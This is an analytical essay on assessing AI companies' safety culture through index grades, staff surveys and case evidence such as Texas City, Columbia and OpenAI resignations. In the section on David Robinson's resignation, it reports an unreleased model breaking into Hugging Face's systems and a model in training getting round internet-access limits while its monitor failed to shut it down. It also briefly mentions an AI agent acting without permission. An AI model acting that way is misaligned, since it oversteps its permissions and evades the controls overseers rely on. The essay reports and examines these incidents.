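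Comparing the grades shows how closely the domains are correlated. The table gives the grades for three domains from the summer 2026 edition, with the number the Future of Life Institute assigns to each letter.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Governance | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− (2.7) | B (3.0) | B− (2.7) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | C (2.0) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | C− (1.7) | C (2.0) |
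| Meta | C− (1.7) | D+ (1.3) | D− (0.7) |
| Z.ai | D− (0.7) | F (0) | C− (1.7) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.7) | D− (0.7) | C− (1.7) |
| xAI | D (1.0) | F (0) | F (0) |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | F (0) | D− (0.7) |
| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) |

To calculate a correlation, take each company's distance from the average in both domains, multiply the two distances, and add up the products for all nine companies. Then divide by the square root of the two domains' sums of squared distances, multiplied together. For frameworks and governance this gives:

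r = 8.07 ÷ √(7.76 × 9.66) = 0.93

The same calculation gives 0.70 for frameworks and current harms, and 0.77 for governance and current harms. The grades cannot show that good governance produces good frameworks, or that either reduces harm.

The same panel graded all three domains, so the rater effect that Berg and his colleagues described could produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose the true quality of two domains is unrelated, with a variance of 1 in each, and reviewers add to both grades the same general impression of the company, which also has a variance of 1. The impression then makes up half the variance of each grade, and the two sets of grades have a correlation of 0.5.

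Disclosure also affects both domains together. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework of their own, and reviewers found little or nothing to assess about their whistleblowing systems. All four got a D− or an F in both domains. The high correlation between frameworks and governance may largely reflect whether companies publish documents.

The current harms domain also partly measures procedures. The Future of Life Institute says it covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", but its nine indicators include watermarking of AI-made content, protection against users retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and policies on military use. Reviewers also consider how a company responded to incidents, and they gave Alibaba Cloud credit for properly addressing one in which an AI agent had acted without permission. A company with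 good procedures would do well on several of these indicators whatever harm its products had caused.

Nine companies are too few to separate these influences. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. The top three companies also account for most of the apparent link with harms. Among the other six, the correlation with current harms is only 0.12 for frameworks and 0.24 for governance, while the correlation between frameworks and governance is still 0.75. With only six companies, these figures are also very uncertain.

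The OECD handbook advises against analyzing an index's structure statistically when the index has few cases relative to its number of indicators. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators and nine companies, so no technique could establish from its grades which indicators measure the same thing.

Double counting has little effect on the index's ranking. Without the governance domain, totals recalculated from the letter grades put the nine companies in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI narrows from 0.45 to 0.34 points. Anthropic's first place therefore doesn't depend on the overlap, and the governance domain adds almost nothing to the ranking.

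The index weights its six domains equally, but a domain's influence on the total also depends on how much its grades vary. Every company did badly in existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling extremely capable future systems. Grades there range only from F to D+, which gives the domain the least influence of the six. It can separate two companies by at most 1.3 ÷ 6 = 0.22 points in the total, while governance, with grades from F to B, can separate them by up to 0.50.

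### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to publish separate scores for procedures, outcomes and culture without adding them up. Developer A would have 80 for procedures and 64 for outcomes, B would have 50 and 66, and readers could decide which mattered more. Real companies' scores can be just as uneven. In one version of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave OpenAI 32 per cent for sharing information about risks and 0 for planning, while Google DeepMind got 13 and 26.

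Profiles take more effort to read, and many readers will add up the scores in their heads anyway. Stein-Perlman regarded his scorecard mostly as a collection of information, but when a reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked why the site then showed so many numbers, he defended them because he thought they conveyed real information that a more cautious design would lose. One of the site's designers added that they help people find the categories where companies differ most. Separate scores also don't help when the assessor has inferred the culture score from procedures, because a culture score in its own column may look like independent confirmation.

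A gate is a minimum requirement that other strengths cannot offset. For example, an assessor might cap a company's grade at C unless a body independent of its executives can stop a launch. Gates suit formative indicators, which measure the parts that make up a quality, because high scores on other parts cannot hide a missing one. They also reduce double counting, since passing a gate adds no points.

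A gate of this kind would treat the leading companies differently from the governance grades. OpenAI would pass because its board's safety committee can reverse a launch decision, although a gate based on documents cannot show whether the committee would ever do so. Anthropic has the higher grade, but the Future of Life Institute could not tell whether Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a launch. The clearest exception is that both must approve a launch Anthropic justifies largely by arguing that competitors pose greater risks. Gates also make small errors matter more, because one wrong judgement can lower a company's result by a whole grade.

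The OECD handbook describes a softer alternative, the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. A company that scores 90 for testing and 10 for the power to stop a launch has an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. Under the geometric mean, the company gains more by raising its lower score than by improving its testing further. But multiplying scores does not remove the overlap between them, so a strong culture that improves both procedures and outcomes will still raise the result twice.

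Adjusting the weights looks more exact. The university dean could give publications 46 per cent of the weight, and teaching and administration 27 per cent each, and all three would have equal influence on the total. For the two developers, however, the adjustment leads to an odd result. With a weight of *w* on procedures and 1 − *w* on outcomes, the total effect of procedures is:

w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 + 0.4w

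For procedures and everything else to count equally, this must be 0.5, so *w* must be −0.25. The assessor would have to subtract points for good procedures, because even a score based on outcomes alone gives procedures 60 per cent of the influence. Paruolo and colleagues found a similar problem in real indices, where correlations often meant that no set of ordinary weights could produce the influence the builders had announced. An assessor of AI developers would also have to know the figure of 0.6, and nine companies are too few to estimate it.

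The last remedy is to score only the part of a measure that the other measures do not explain. The assessor subtracts 0.6P from the outcomes score, rescales the remainder to get T, and averages T with the procedures score. Developer A then scores 60 and Developer B scores 70.

| Method | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures and outcomes, half each | 72 | 58 |
| The same plus culture inferred from procedures, a third each | 75 | 55 |
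| Outcomes alone | 64 | 66 |
| Procedures and the leftover part of outcomes, half each | 60 | 70 |

This gives the same scores as the weight of −0.25 but is easier to defend in public. The method makes sense only if the assessor wants to reward T. If T is mostly luck, the method removes the useful part of the outcomes score and leaves mostly luck.

The method suits culture better, because the leftover part of culture is what matters in situations that procedures don't cover. But the remainder is small and its error is large. In the AI Safety Index, a straight line that predicts each company's governance grade from its frameworks grade misses by about 0.3 points on average, which is one step on the letter scale. An assessor who used those misses to measure governance would be ranking companies largely on reviewers' choices between adjacent grades, such as C and C−.

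For most purposes, the least misleading approach would be to score procedures and results separately and to treat the power to stop a launch as a minimum requirement. Neither step requires knowing how strongly procedures affect outcomes, and readers who need a total can still choose their own weights.

No method of combining scores can recover information that the assessor never collected. If the assessor inferred culture only from procedures, subtracting the procedures leaves zero for every company, even if their cultures differ. A useful measure of culture needs evidence that could count against a company with excellent procedures or in favor of one with poor procedures.

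## Asking the staff: surveys and interviews

In the example of the late test, the tester who found the fault knows whether reporting it felt safe, but no policy or system card records this. An assessor could ask, and the answers might contradict the company's documents.

### How a safety culture survey works

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, started work on a staff survey after a runway collision in Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002. It has since used the survey in 33 countries. Kirwan, Reader and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Curve*, describe the method and their attempts to extend it to airlines and aircraft manufacturers.

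Staff rate how far they agree with about 55 statements on a five-point scale. The statements cover up to 11 dimensions of safety culture, including management's commitment to safety, speaking up, staffing and fatigue. Some statements go to everyone and others only to people in operations, such as controllers and engineers. *Survey on safety culture*, a similar questionnaire from the Swedish organisation Prevent, includes the statements "I have enough time to work safely" and "I can point out failures in safety without risking negative consequences".

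Before the survey opens, the organisers adapt its wording to the workplace and get senior managers to support it. Respondents state their role but not their name. Their answers go straight to an outside body, typically a university, and neither EUROCONTROL nor the employer sees the raw data. The survey closes after a month, and the analysts then calculate a score for each dimension.

A low score for fatigue doesn't show why people are tired, so the organisers hold workshops for people who do similar work, show them the results and ask about the causes. At easyJet, the workshops linked fatigue to how the airline arranged its rosters. The whole process takes between six months and a year, and some employers consider the workshops the most valuable part.

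Assessors can also rely mainly on interviews. In the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) guide for assessing national aviation authorities, managers and staff answer matching questions, and the interviewer rates each answer low, medium or high. One question is what usually triggers action to improve safety. The rating is low if the authority acts only after a serious event or when forced to, and high if it also acts on staff reports and early trends.

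Nearly every question in the guide asks for examples, which makes the questions harder to answer with slogans. The guide also recommends interviewing equal numbers of managers and staff. If managers say nobody has to depart from procedures but staff describe doing so every week, the interviewer has found a problem that neither group's answers would have revealed alone.

Some evidence suggests that the questionnaires work. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation*, a review of 23 studies, found that aviation questionnaires cover much the same themes as those in other high-risk industries, and concluded that they have some validity. SKYbrary reports that when two teams surveyed the same organisation independently, their results were comparable. This suggests that the results are reliable, but both surveys could have missed the same problem.

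### The survey before the blowout

Workers on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, completed a safety culture survey in 2003. On 28 November 2004, gas escaped from a damaged well and bubbled up through the sea beneath the platform. According to World Oil (2008), helicopters took most of the crew to nearby platforms while about 35 people stayed to regain control of the well. They stopped the leak by pumping heavy drilling mud into the well. Lindberg, of the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, writes that only chance and favourable circumstances prevented a major accident with multiple deaths.

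In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout. Antonsen also published an article on this comparison in 2009, which Strauch (2015) summarises in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* Before the blowout, staff believed that people on the platform followed procedures and reported incidents. The investigation, a second questionnaire and interviews with more than 150 workers all showed that people did so considerably less than the first survey had suggested.

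Statoil, the company that ran the platform, reached similar conclusions. Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* reports that its internal inquiry blamed poor planning, a weak understanding of the risk and a failure to follow the company's own rules. A later analysis, described in Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), added that responsibilities had become unclear and that the organisation had weakened its safety barriers by not sufficiently welcoming professional objections and critical questions.

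Antonsen suggested that the workers may have become complacent and developed a "blind spot". Someone who regards a shortcut as the normal way to do the job can honestly say they follow procedures. Antonsen argued that surveys cannot capture the basic assumptions at the core of a culture, and that insiders and outsiders have to uncover them together.

The gap between the survey and the investigations may also have other causes. Statoil had taken over the platform only in January 2003, and in its analysis it blamed organisational changes that staff had not properly understood. Some of the problems could have developed after the survey. Investigators also had hindsight, and they might have found broken rules on any platform they examined as closely. World Oil notes that the crew violated several safety regulations to bring the well under control.

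The passage of time is a less likely explanation in a Dutch case. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports a survey of a military helicopter squadron in September 2013. In October, one of the squadron's crews hit a light post with the rotor blades while taxiing. For each of the survey's 28 items, respondents had chosen from five descriptions of a workplace, which were neutrally worded and randomly ordered to make it hard to tell which was supposed to be best. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 members replied, and most of their answers described a mature safety culture in which, for example, commanders trusted crews to break a rule when safety required it.

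The accident investigators found that the co-pilot had noticed the post and decided not to mention it. The crew had also turned left without clearance from the loadmaster, the crew member who watches the surroundings. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey predicted the opposite of what happened, because the investigators traced the accident to some of the features that had scored well.

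A single accident can't support a conclusion that strong. Both cases attracted attention because an accident followed a survey, and a squadron that scored well and then had an uneventful year would probably not have been written about. Even if survey scores predict safety as well as the modest correlations in the nuclear study suggest, some accidents will happen at workplaces with excellent scores. The two cases do show that a good score gives little assurance that any particular workplace is safe.

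### Fear, blind spots and averages

Anonymity matters when staff know about a problem and are afraid to mention it. If the workers on Snorre Alpha answered honestly, it would not have helped much there. DNV's *Can a company really measure its own safety culture?* warns that staff can justifiably doubt their anonymity when a company of fewer than 50 people surveys itself. In a bigger company, a respondent's team, grade and years of service may be enough to identify them.

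People who are afraid to raise concerns may not reply to a survey. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 600 feel free to raise safety concerns and 400 don't. If 60 per cent of the first group reply and 30 per cent of the second, the company receives 360 favourable answers and 120 unfavourable ones. The published result would be 75 per cent favourable, above the 70 per cent that the Future of Life Institute describes as good practice, although the true figure is 60 per cent. The overall response rate would be 48 per cent, about the same as in the nuclear study, so an assessor would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

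The purpose of a survey can also affect the answers. If managers' bonuses depend on the score, a team that likes its manager has a reason to score generously. Other surveys may give people a reason to complain. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, supported a survey on whether insecure contracts affect safety culture. The organisers hoped for 2,000 responses and received 7,239, and pilots on insecure contracts generally gave lower scores. Kirwan and colleagues take the many positive answers as evidence that pilots were not just airing grievances. That is reasonable, but pilots with strong feelings about their contracts were probably more likely to take part.

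Averages hide differences between teams. If 80 per cent of a company's 900 engineers and sales staff agree that safety comes before deadlines, but only 30 per cent of the other 100 employees, who work on launches, do, the company-wide figure is 75 per cent. Kirwan and colleagues encountered this problem when they surveyed the design division of Airbus, which has about 2,000 of the company's 70,000 employees. The results were positive, but the researchers did not think they necessarily applied to the rest of Airbus. Scoring each team separately would help, but the scores would be noisier. Strauch cites the researcher Frank Guldenmund's criticism that groups with a common culture are often too small for random influences to average out.

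Managers can also improve the score without improving the work. They could run the survey just after a safety campaign, or train staff to recognise the approved answers. Even sincere efforts can fail. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes how the Norwegian rail administration did a lot of remedial work after a poor assessment in 2010. When Rolfsen examined the remedies a year later, they seemed to have much the same organisational weaknesses they were meant to cure.

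A safety programme can also have little to do with how people work. Strauch describes research by the sociologist Walker, who worked part-time at a grain company over two years. At monthly safety meetings, Walker saw workers ignore the company's safety specialist or openly challenge him. They might not have admitted this in a survey from head office, but few assessors can spend two years observing a company.

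### What surveys can still find

The usual reply to these criticisms is that surveys work better when organisations repeat them and follow them up with interviews. Repetition helps when the bias is stable. If staff overrate their compliance with procedures by 15 points every year, each score is too high, but a ten-point fall from one year to the next is still informative.

*RNNP*, from Norway's offshore regulator Havtil, describes a 2017 survey in which workers' assessments of safety culture had worsened. Serious injuries had also risen, even though the indicators of major accident risk were improving. The regulator then sent researchers to interview workers, and more of them now worried that recent changes had unintentionally increased risk. Someone looking only at the major accident indicators would have concluded that safety was improving.

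Staff can also admit things in surveys that are unlikely to appear in a company's documents. In 2010 the same regulator questioned 231 platform chiefs, operations leaders, technical staff and worker representatives. According to NewsInEnglish.no's *Survey reveals offshore risk* (2010), some admitted that operations had gone ahead without measures to reduce the risk. At Boeing's European research arm, a survey showed that accidents were so rare that the company was collecting little information about near misses, and the company changed its reporting as a result.

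Most of the aviation examples come from people who run these surveys and believe in them. They also show surveys finding problems, which is easier to demonstrate than the absence of problems. An assessor can reasonably treat a bad result as a reason to investigate and give much less weight to a good one. Interviews are necessary whether the result is good or bad, because they don't always agree with surveys. At easyJet the workshops matched the questionnaire, but at the Norwegian rail administration interviews gave different results from the questionnaires, and Rolfsen concluded that questionnaires alone were insufficient.

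### Surveys of AI company staff

The AI industry has nothing comparable to the EUROCONTROL programme. The closest thing is a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees who raise concerns. Anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take it. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. A five-minute core survey and an optional ten-minute extension cover awareness of concerns that people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how staff evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them.

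AIWI openly addresses some common sources of survey error. It says it will not compare or rank companies, so staff have no reason to make their employer look better or worse. Every question is optional. But because respondents don't have to name their employer, the survey cannot reliably tell one company's culture from another's, which is what an assessor most wants to know.

An open survey also has to keep impostors out without identifying anyone. AIWI includes questions about trivial details that only insiders would know, and looks for contradictory answers. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A cautious employee who noticed both statements might not take part.

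When AIWI previously surveyed frontier AI staff, most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Roughly half were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's questions are unlikely to be typical employees, so how far these results apply to other staff depends on how many people answered and how AIWI found them.

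The first result is still useful because it concerns a fact, whether respondents know about the policy, and their answers depend less on mood than a rating of management's commitment would. The second suggests a limit on all such surveys. Half of those asked might see a fault in a safety test and not mention it in a survey because they were unsure that it mattered.

AIWI's interviews suggest why people stay quiet. In *Call on AI companies*, one insider admits knowing little about the company's whistleblowing procedures and adds that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expects that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A ban on retaliation may not reassure that person, because subtle consequences are hard to prove. These quotations were chosen for a campaign to make companies publish their policies, so they don't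 show how common such worries are.

Press reports give similar evidence. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which 82 per cent of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. But "AI workers" may include many people outside the leading developers, and the figure may include people who stayed silent only once. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story and is good evidence that the fear exists at both companies. The sources were not a random sample, however, so we can't use them to calculate what share of the staff agrees.

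### When the company answers for itself

Companies, rather than individual employees, answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for its AI Safety Index. Five of the nine companies replied in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Their replies are self-reports, like their published policies, but may include details they have not published elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asks who has primary responsibility for overseeing the whistleblowing function, with options such as the board, the legal department and human resources. A company's lawyers can answer that accurately, but they can't say whether a particular tester knows about the function or trusts it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI's channels run through the same legal team that would defend the company against a complaint, which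 could give staff a reason to distrust them.

Missing replies from companies create a similar problem to missing employees. The five companies that answered in 2026 also took the top five places in the Future of Life Institute's index. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade, because the institute counts participation as an indicator and the answers give it more evidence to credit. The ranking cannot show how much each of these contributed.

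### Shares, secrecy and new colleagues

Employees of AI companies often have a financial stake in them. Transformer points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that those who lose their jobs could also lose lucrative future payouts. They therefore have more to fear from being identified than someone who risks only a salary. Anonymity reduces that fear, but an employee with shares still has a reason to want a good published score, since a bad one might lower the value of the company. A confidential survey for the board would avoid this bias, but outsiders would not see the results.

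Confidentiality agreements mainly affect surveys by outsiders. Staff may be willing to say that they "somewhat disagree" with a statement about deadlines, but not to describe the unreleased model that prompted the answer. The details that make ICAO's interviews informative are the ones most likely to be secret. Some former employees have said publicly why they left, but agreements not to criticise the company (non-disparagement clauses) can prevent others from doing so. According to *Call on AI companies*, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after public pressure over its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Surveys of current staff exclude former employees, so scores may rise when the most worried people resign.

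The teams whose answers matter most may be small. If a company has eight people testing for biological risks, managers could learn a good deal about each of them from the team's score. An outside university running the survey could withhold results for any group of fewer than, say, ten people and combine the testers' answers with those of a larger department, but the average might then hide the testers' concerns. Interviews by an outsider who reports only general themes would preserve more of those concerns, although colleagues may still guess who said what.

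Fast hiring makes survey results hard to compare from year to year. Suppose a company doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 people in a year. In the first survey, 60 per cent agree that they could delay a launch over a safety concern. A year later, only 50 per cent of the original staff agree, but 80 per cent of the newcomers do, perhaps because they have not yet seen a test fall behind schedule. The company's score rises to 65 per cent, even though the people who know it best have become more pessimistic. Reporting results by length of service would reveal the decline, but in a team of eight it would also make it easier to work out who gave which answer.

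## Case evidence: accidents, resignations and shelved releases

Cases can supplement surveys, which record what staff will say about safety, by showing what people did when safety conflicted with other goals. After two American disasters, investigators inferred an organisation's culture from its decisions, and critics of AI developers now argue in much the same way.

### Texas City and Columbia

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, overfilled a tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid spilled from a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing fifteen people and injuring more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, which reported in January 2007. Silbey discusses the panel's findings on overtime.

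Injury rates at BP's American refineries were improving before the explosion. At Texas City, the 2004 rate was the lowest in the site's history, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion. But injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow. The Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken fewer injuries for good control of fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

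Both bodies inferred the culture largely from decisions. In 1999 BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by a quarter. Most start-ups of the same tower in the previous five years had produced abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, and nobody had investigated those start-ups as near misses. Any one of these choices could have been an ordinary mistake, but different managers had made similar choices for years, so it was reasonable to attribute them to culture.

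The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA's organisational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

The board reconstructed sixteen days of meetings, emails and phone calls. Engineers who had seen the launch film tried three times to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and managers let the requests drop or cancelled them. The team managing the mission should have met every day but met only five times. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, although NASA normally demanded proof that it was safe. NASA had also promised to deliver a major part of the space station by February 2004, and managers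 had received a screensaver that counted down to the date.

Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a similar drift in the years leading up to the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and called it the normalisation of deviance. The board's argument is stronger because the pattern recurred seventeen years later, after many of the people had changed. But part of the failure was technical, because engineers estimated the damage with software that relied on tests of debris hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit Columbia. A better culture would not have corrected the software, though it might have got the engineers the photographs they wanted.

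### Knowing how it ended

Investigators know how an accident turned out, and this affects how they read the earlier evidence. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who were told the outcome of a historical conflict judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who were not told. Anyone who reads NASA's emails about the space shuttle Columbia today knows that its wing had a hole in it. NASA's managers did not know this during the flight, and every shuttle had returned after a long series of earlier foam strikes.

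Studying only failures creates a separate problem, which would remain even if investigators didn't know how each case ended. In a hypothetical example, managers refuse engineers' requests for extra checks in 60 of 100 projects. Five projects end in disaster, and investigators find a refused request in four of them. Because 60 per cent of all projects had a refusal, we would expect to find one in about three of the five disasters even if refusals made no difference, so finding four is weak evidence that they did.

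The comparison an assessor needs is between projects with and without a refusal:

- with a refusal: 4 ÷ 60 = 6.7 per cent end in disaster
- without a refusal: 1 ÷ 40 = 2.5 per cent end in disaster

In this example, refusals are associated with nearly three times the risk, so the investigators are right to worry about them. But 56 of the 60 projects with a refusal ended well, and nobody wrote a report on those. An assessor who predicted a disaster from one refusal would nearly always be wrong.

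The Baker panel avoided some of this because it examined all five of BP's American refineries, including four that had not had such an explosion. It found instances at every refinery where people tolerated serious departures from safe practice. That makes a company-wide problem more believable, but it also means that a refinery can have the problem for a long time without an explosion.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

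Perhaps the closest thing to such an inquiry at an AI developer is the law firm WilmerHale's review of the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed him in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. He did, most of the old directors left, and more business-minded ones replaced them. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and said that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

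Whatever the cause, the episode is good evidence about governance. The board had the formal power to remove the chief executive but lost it in practice within five days because the staff sided with him. An assessor reading the company's legal documents a week earlier would have judged the board to be strong.

The 2024 departures are more direct evidence about culture. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing resources to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike complained that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Lawfare quotes him. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

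The most likely explanation, according to Lawfare, is that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. A shortage of computing power is not enough to support that claim, since nearly every team in an AI company wants more. The complaint is stronger because OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power, so somebody with access to the company's records could check whether the team received it.

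In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, listed eight other colleagues in safety research who had left the company, according to Fortune (2024). They included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who joined Anthropic. Miles Brundage, whose team advised on policies to prepare the company and society for advanced AI, left in October, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024).

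### David Robinson's resignation

The most detailed criticism of an AI developer's culture by a former employee came two years later, on 3 October 2026, when *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson. He had just left OpenAI after three and a half years. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had overseen the safety reports for twelve launches of advanced models and led the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. He had therefore written much of what outside assessors read when they score the company.

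Robinson thought the debate had to go beyond particular rules and new laws to the culture of the companies, which he called "broken" at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him at length from a TechCrunch report. He argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error. The company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. He wrote that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the models become more capable.

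His main example was an incident from the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. After OpenAI tightened its security, its controls failed again when a model in training got round limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, which it was designed to do. These details come from a Chinese summary of the essay, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

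Robinson saw the failed shutdown as typical of the "speed and flexibility" with which people at the company worked, but it could also have been a plain engineering fault. An investigator deciding between these explanations would want to know whether anybody had tested the shutdown beforehand and, if not, whether a launch date was the reason.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the staffer blamed the company's rush from one launch to the next, not individuals. "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", he wrote. He wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but said that he and his colleagues had rarely had time even to consider big changes. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning,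 and he wanted stronger incentives from outside.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", he said. He also listed stronger security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that would catch worrying behaviour earlier. Nearly all of these are procedures. In the statement TechCrunch quoted, he did not dispute what Robinson had written about the pace of work or who worked there.

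Some of Robinson's claims are much easier to check than others.

| What Robinson wrote | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| He never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe | Hiring records |
| Staff seldom had time to consider big changes | Launch schedules, and a list of proposals and what became of them |
| Measures of how well models match human values are coarse | Comparisons of test results with behaviour in use |
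| Trial and error guarantees periodic failures | Several years of incident records |
| The culture is broken | No single record, since this is a judgement about all the others |

The claim about colleagues is the most concrete, though Robinson cannot have met everyone at a company of OpenAI's size. It is also not decisive, because NASA had plenty of people who knew how to make things fly safely, and Columbia's managers did not act on their requests. Hiring from the nuclear industry would help only if the recruits could delay a launch.

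Robinson's comparison understates the need for trial and error. Nuclear operators learn from unplanned shutdowns, and supporters of high-reliability theory came to accept that organisations need some trial and error. His argument is strongest for errors that must not happen even once. According to 爱范儿, he cites Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written of a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future. Robinson reasons that if a director believes this, the company has to get things nearly right the first time.

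How far to trust Robinson depends on the claim. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, notes that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. His team translated between the people who build the models and the public. He is therefore a good witness on what happens to a safety report in the week before a launch, but a weaker one on how dangerous a model is. Marshall credits him with being sceptical of both AI triumphalism and talk of doom when he joined in 2023, but adds that few people can work somewhere for three years without absorbing some of its assumptions.

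### Jacob Coxon, and xAI's critics

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a month before Robinson's essay. Bot Mutiny reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". He could compare the two companies from the inside, which Robinson couldn't. But his central claim was a forecast that AI could cause human extinction, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) observes that nobody can test such predictions.

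Anthropic's leaders also acknowledged the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has called for the whole industry to slow down. Coxon and Hubinger both think the danger is serious, but only Coxon left. Whether people resign depends partly on whether they think they can do more good inside the company, and that belief reveals little about the company's culture.

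xAI's critics in July 2025 had never worked there. The company had just released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, days after an earlier version of its chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report reckless and said that xAI, unlike its rivals, did nothing to assess safety before release and document what it found.

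xAI apologised for the messages and blamed a change to the chatbot's code. Hendrycks, the critic of AI Lab Watch's scoring, was also xAI's safety adviser, and he replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It published a model card the following month.

Barak and Marks worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged in his post. Their motives matter little for the claim that xAI had published no report, which anyone could check, but more for the claim that it had done no testing, which the two men had no means of knowing and which Hendrycks contradicted. A rival's criticism is worth about as much as the public evidence it points to, which in this case was about disclosure. That evidence fits badly with the good marks for culture that SaferAI gave xAI's framework a month later.

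### What a resignation proves

Someone who resigns from a company has usually seen things that no outsider has. Robinson knew how much time his colleagues got to finish a safety report, and Leike knew how much computing power his team received. Former employees can also be more candid than people who still need their manager's approval. For specific facts about their own work, former employees' accounts are some of the best evidence that outsiders get.

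Public resignations over safety are poor evidence of what most staff think. The people who leave over safety were the most worried, and only a small share of them write essays about it. People who leave also influence one another. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in late 2024, gave Brundage's departure and the closure of his team among her reasons. An assessor who counts the two departures as independent signs of a bad culture is partly counting the same event twice.

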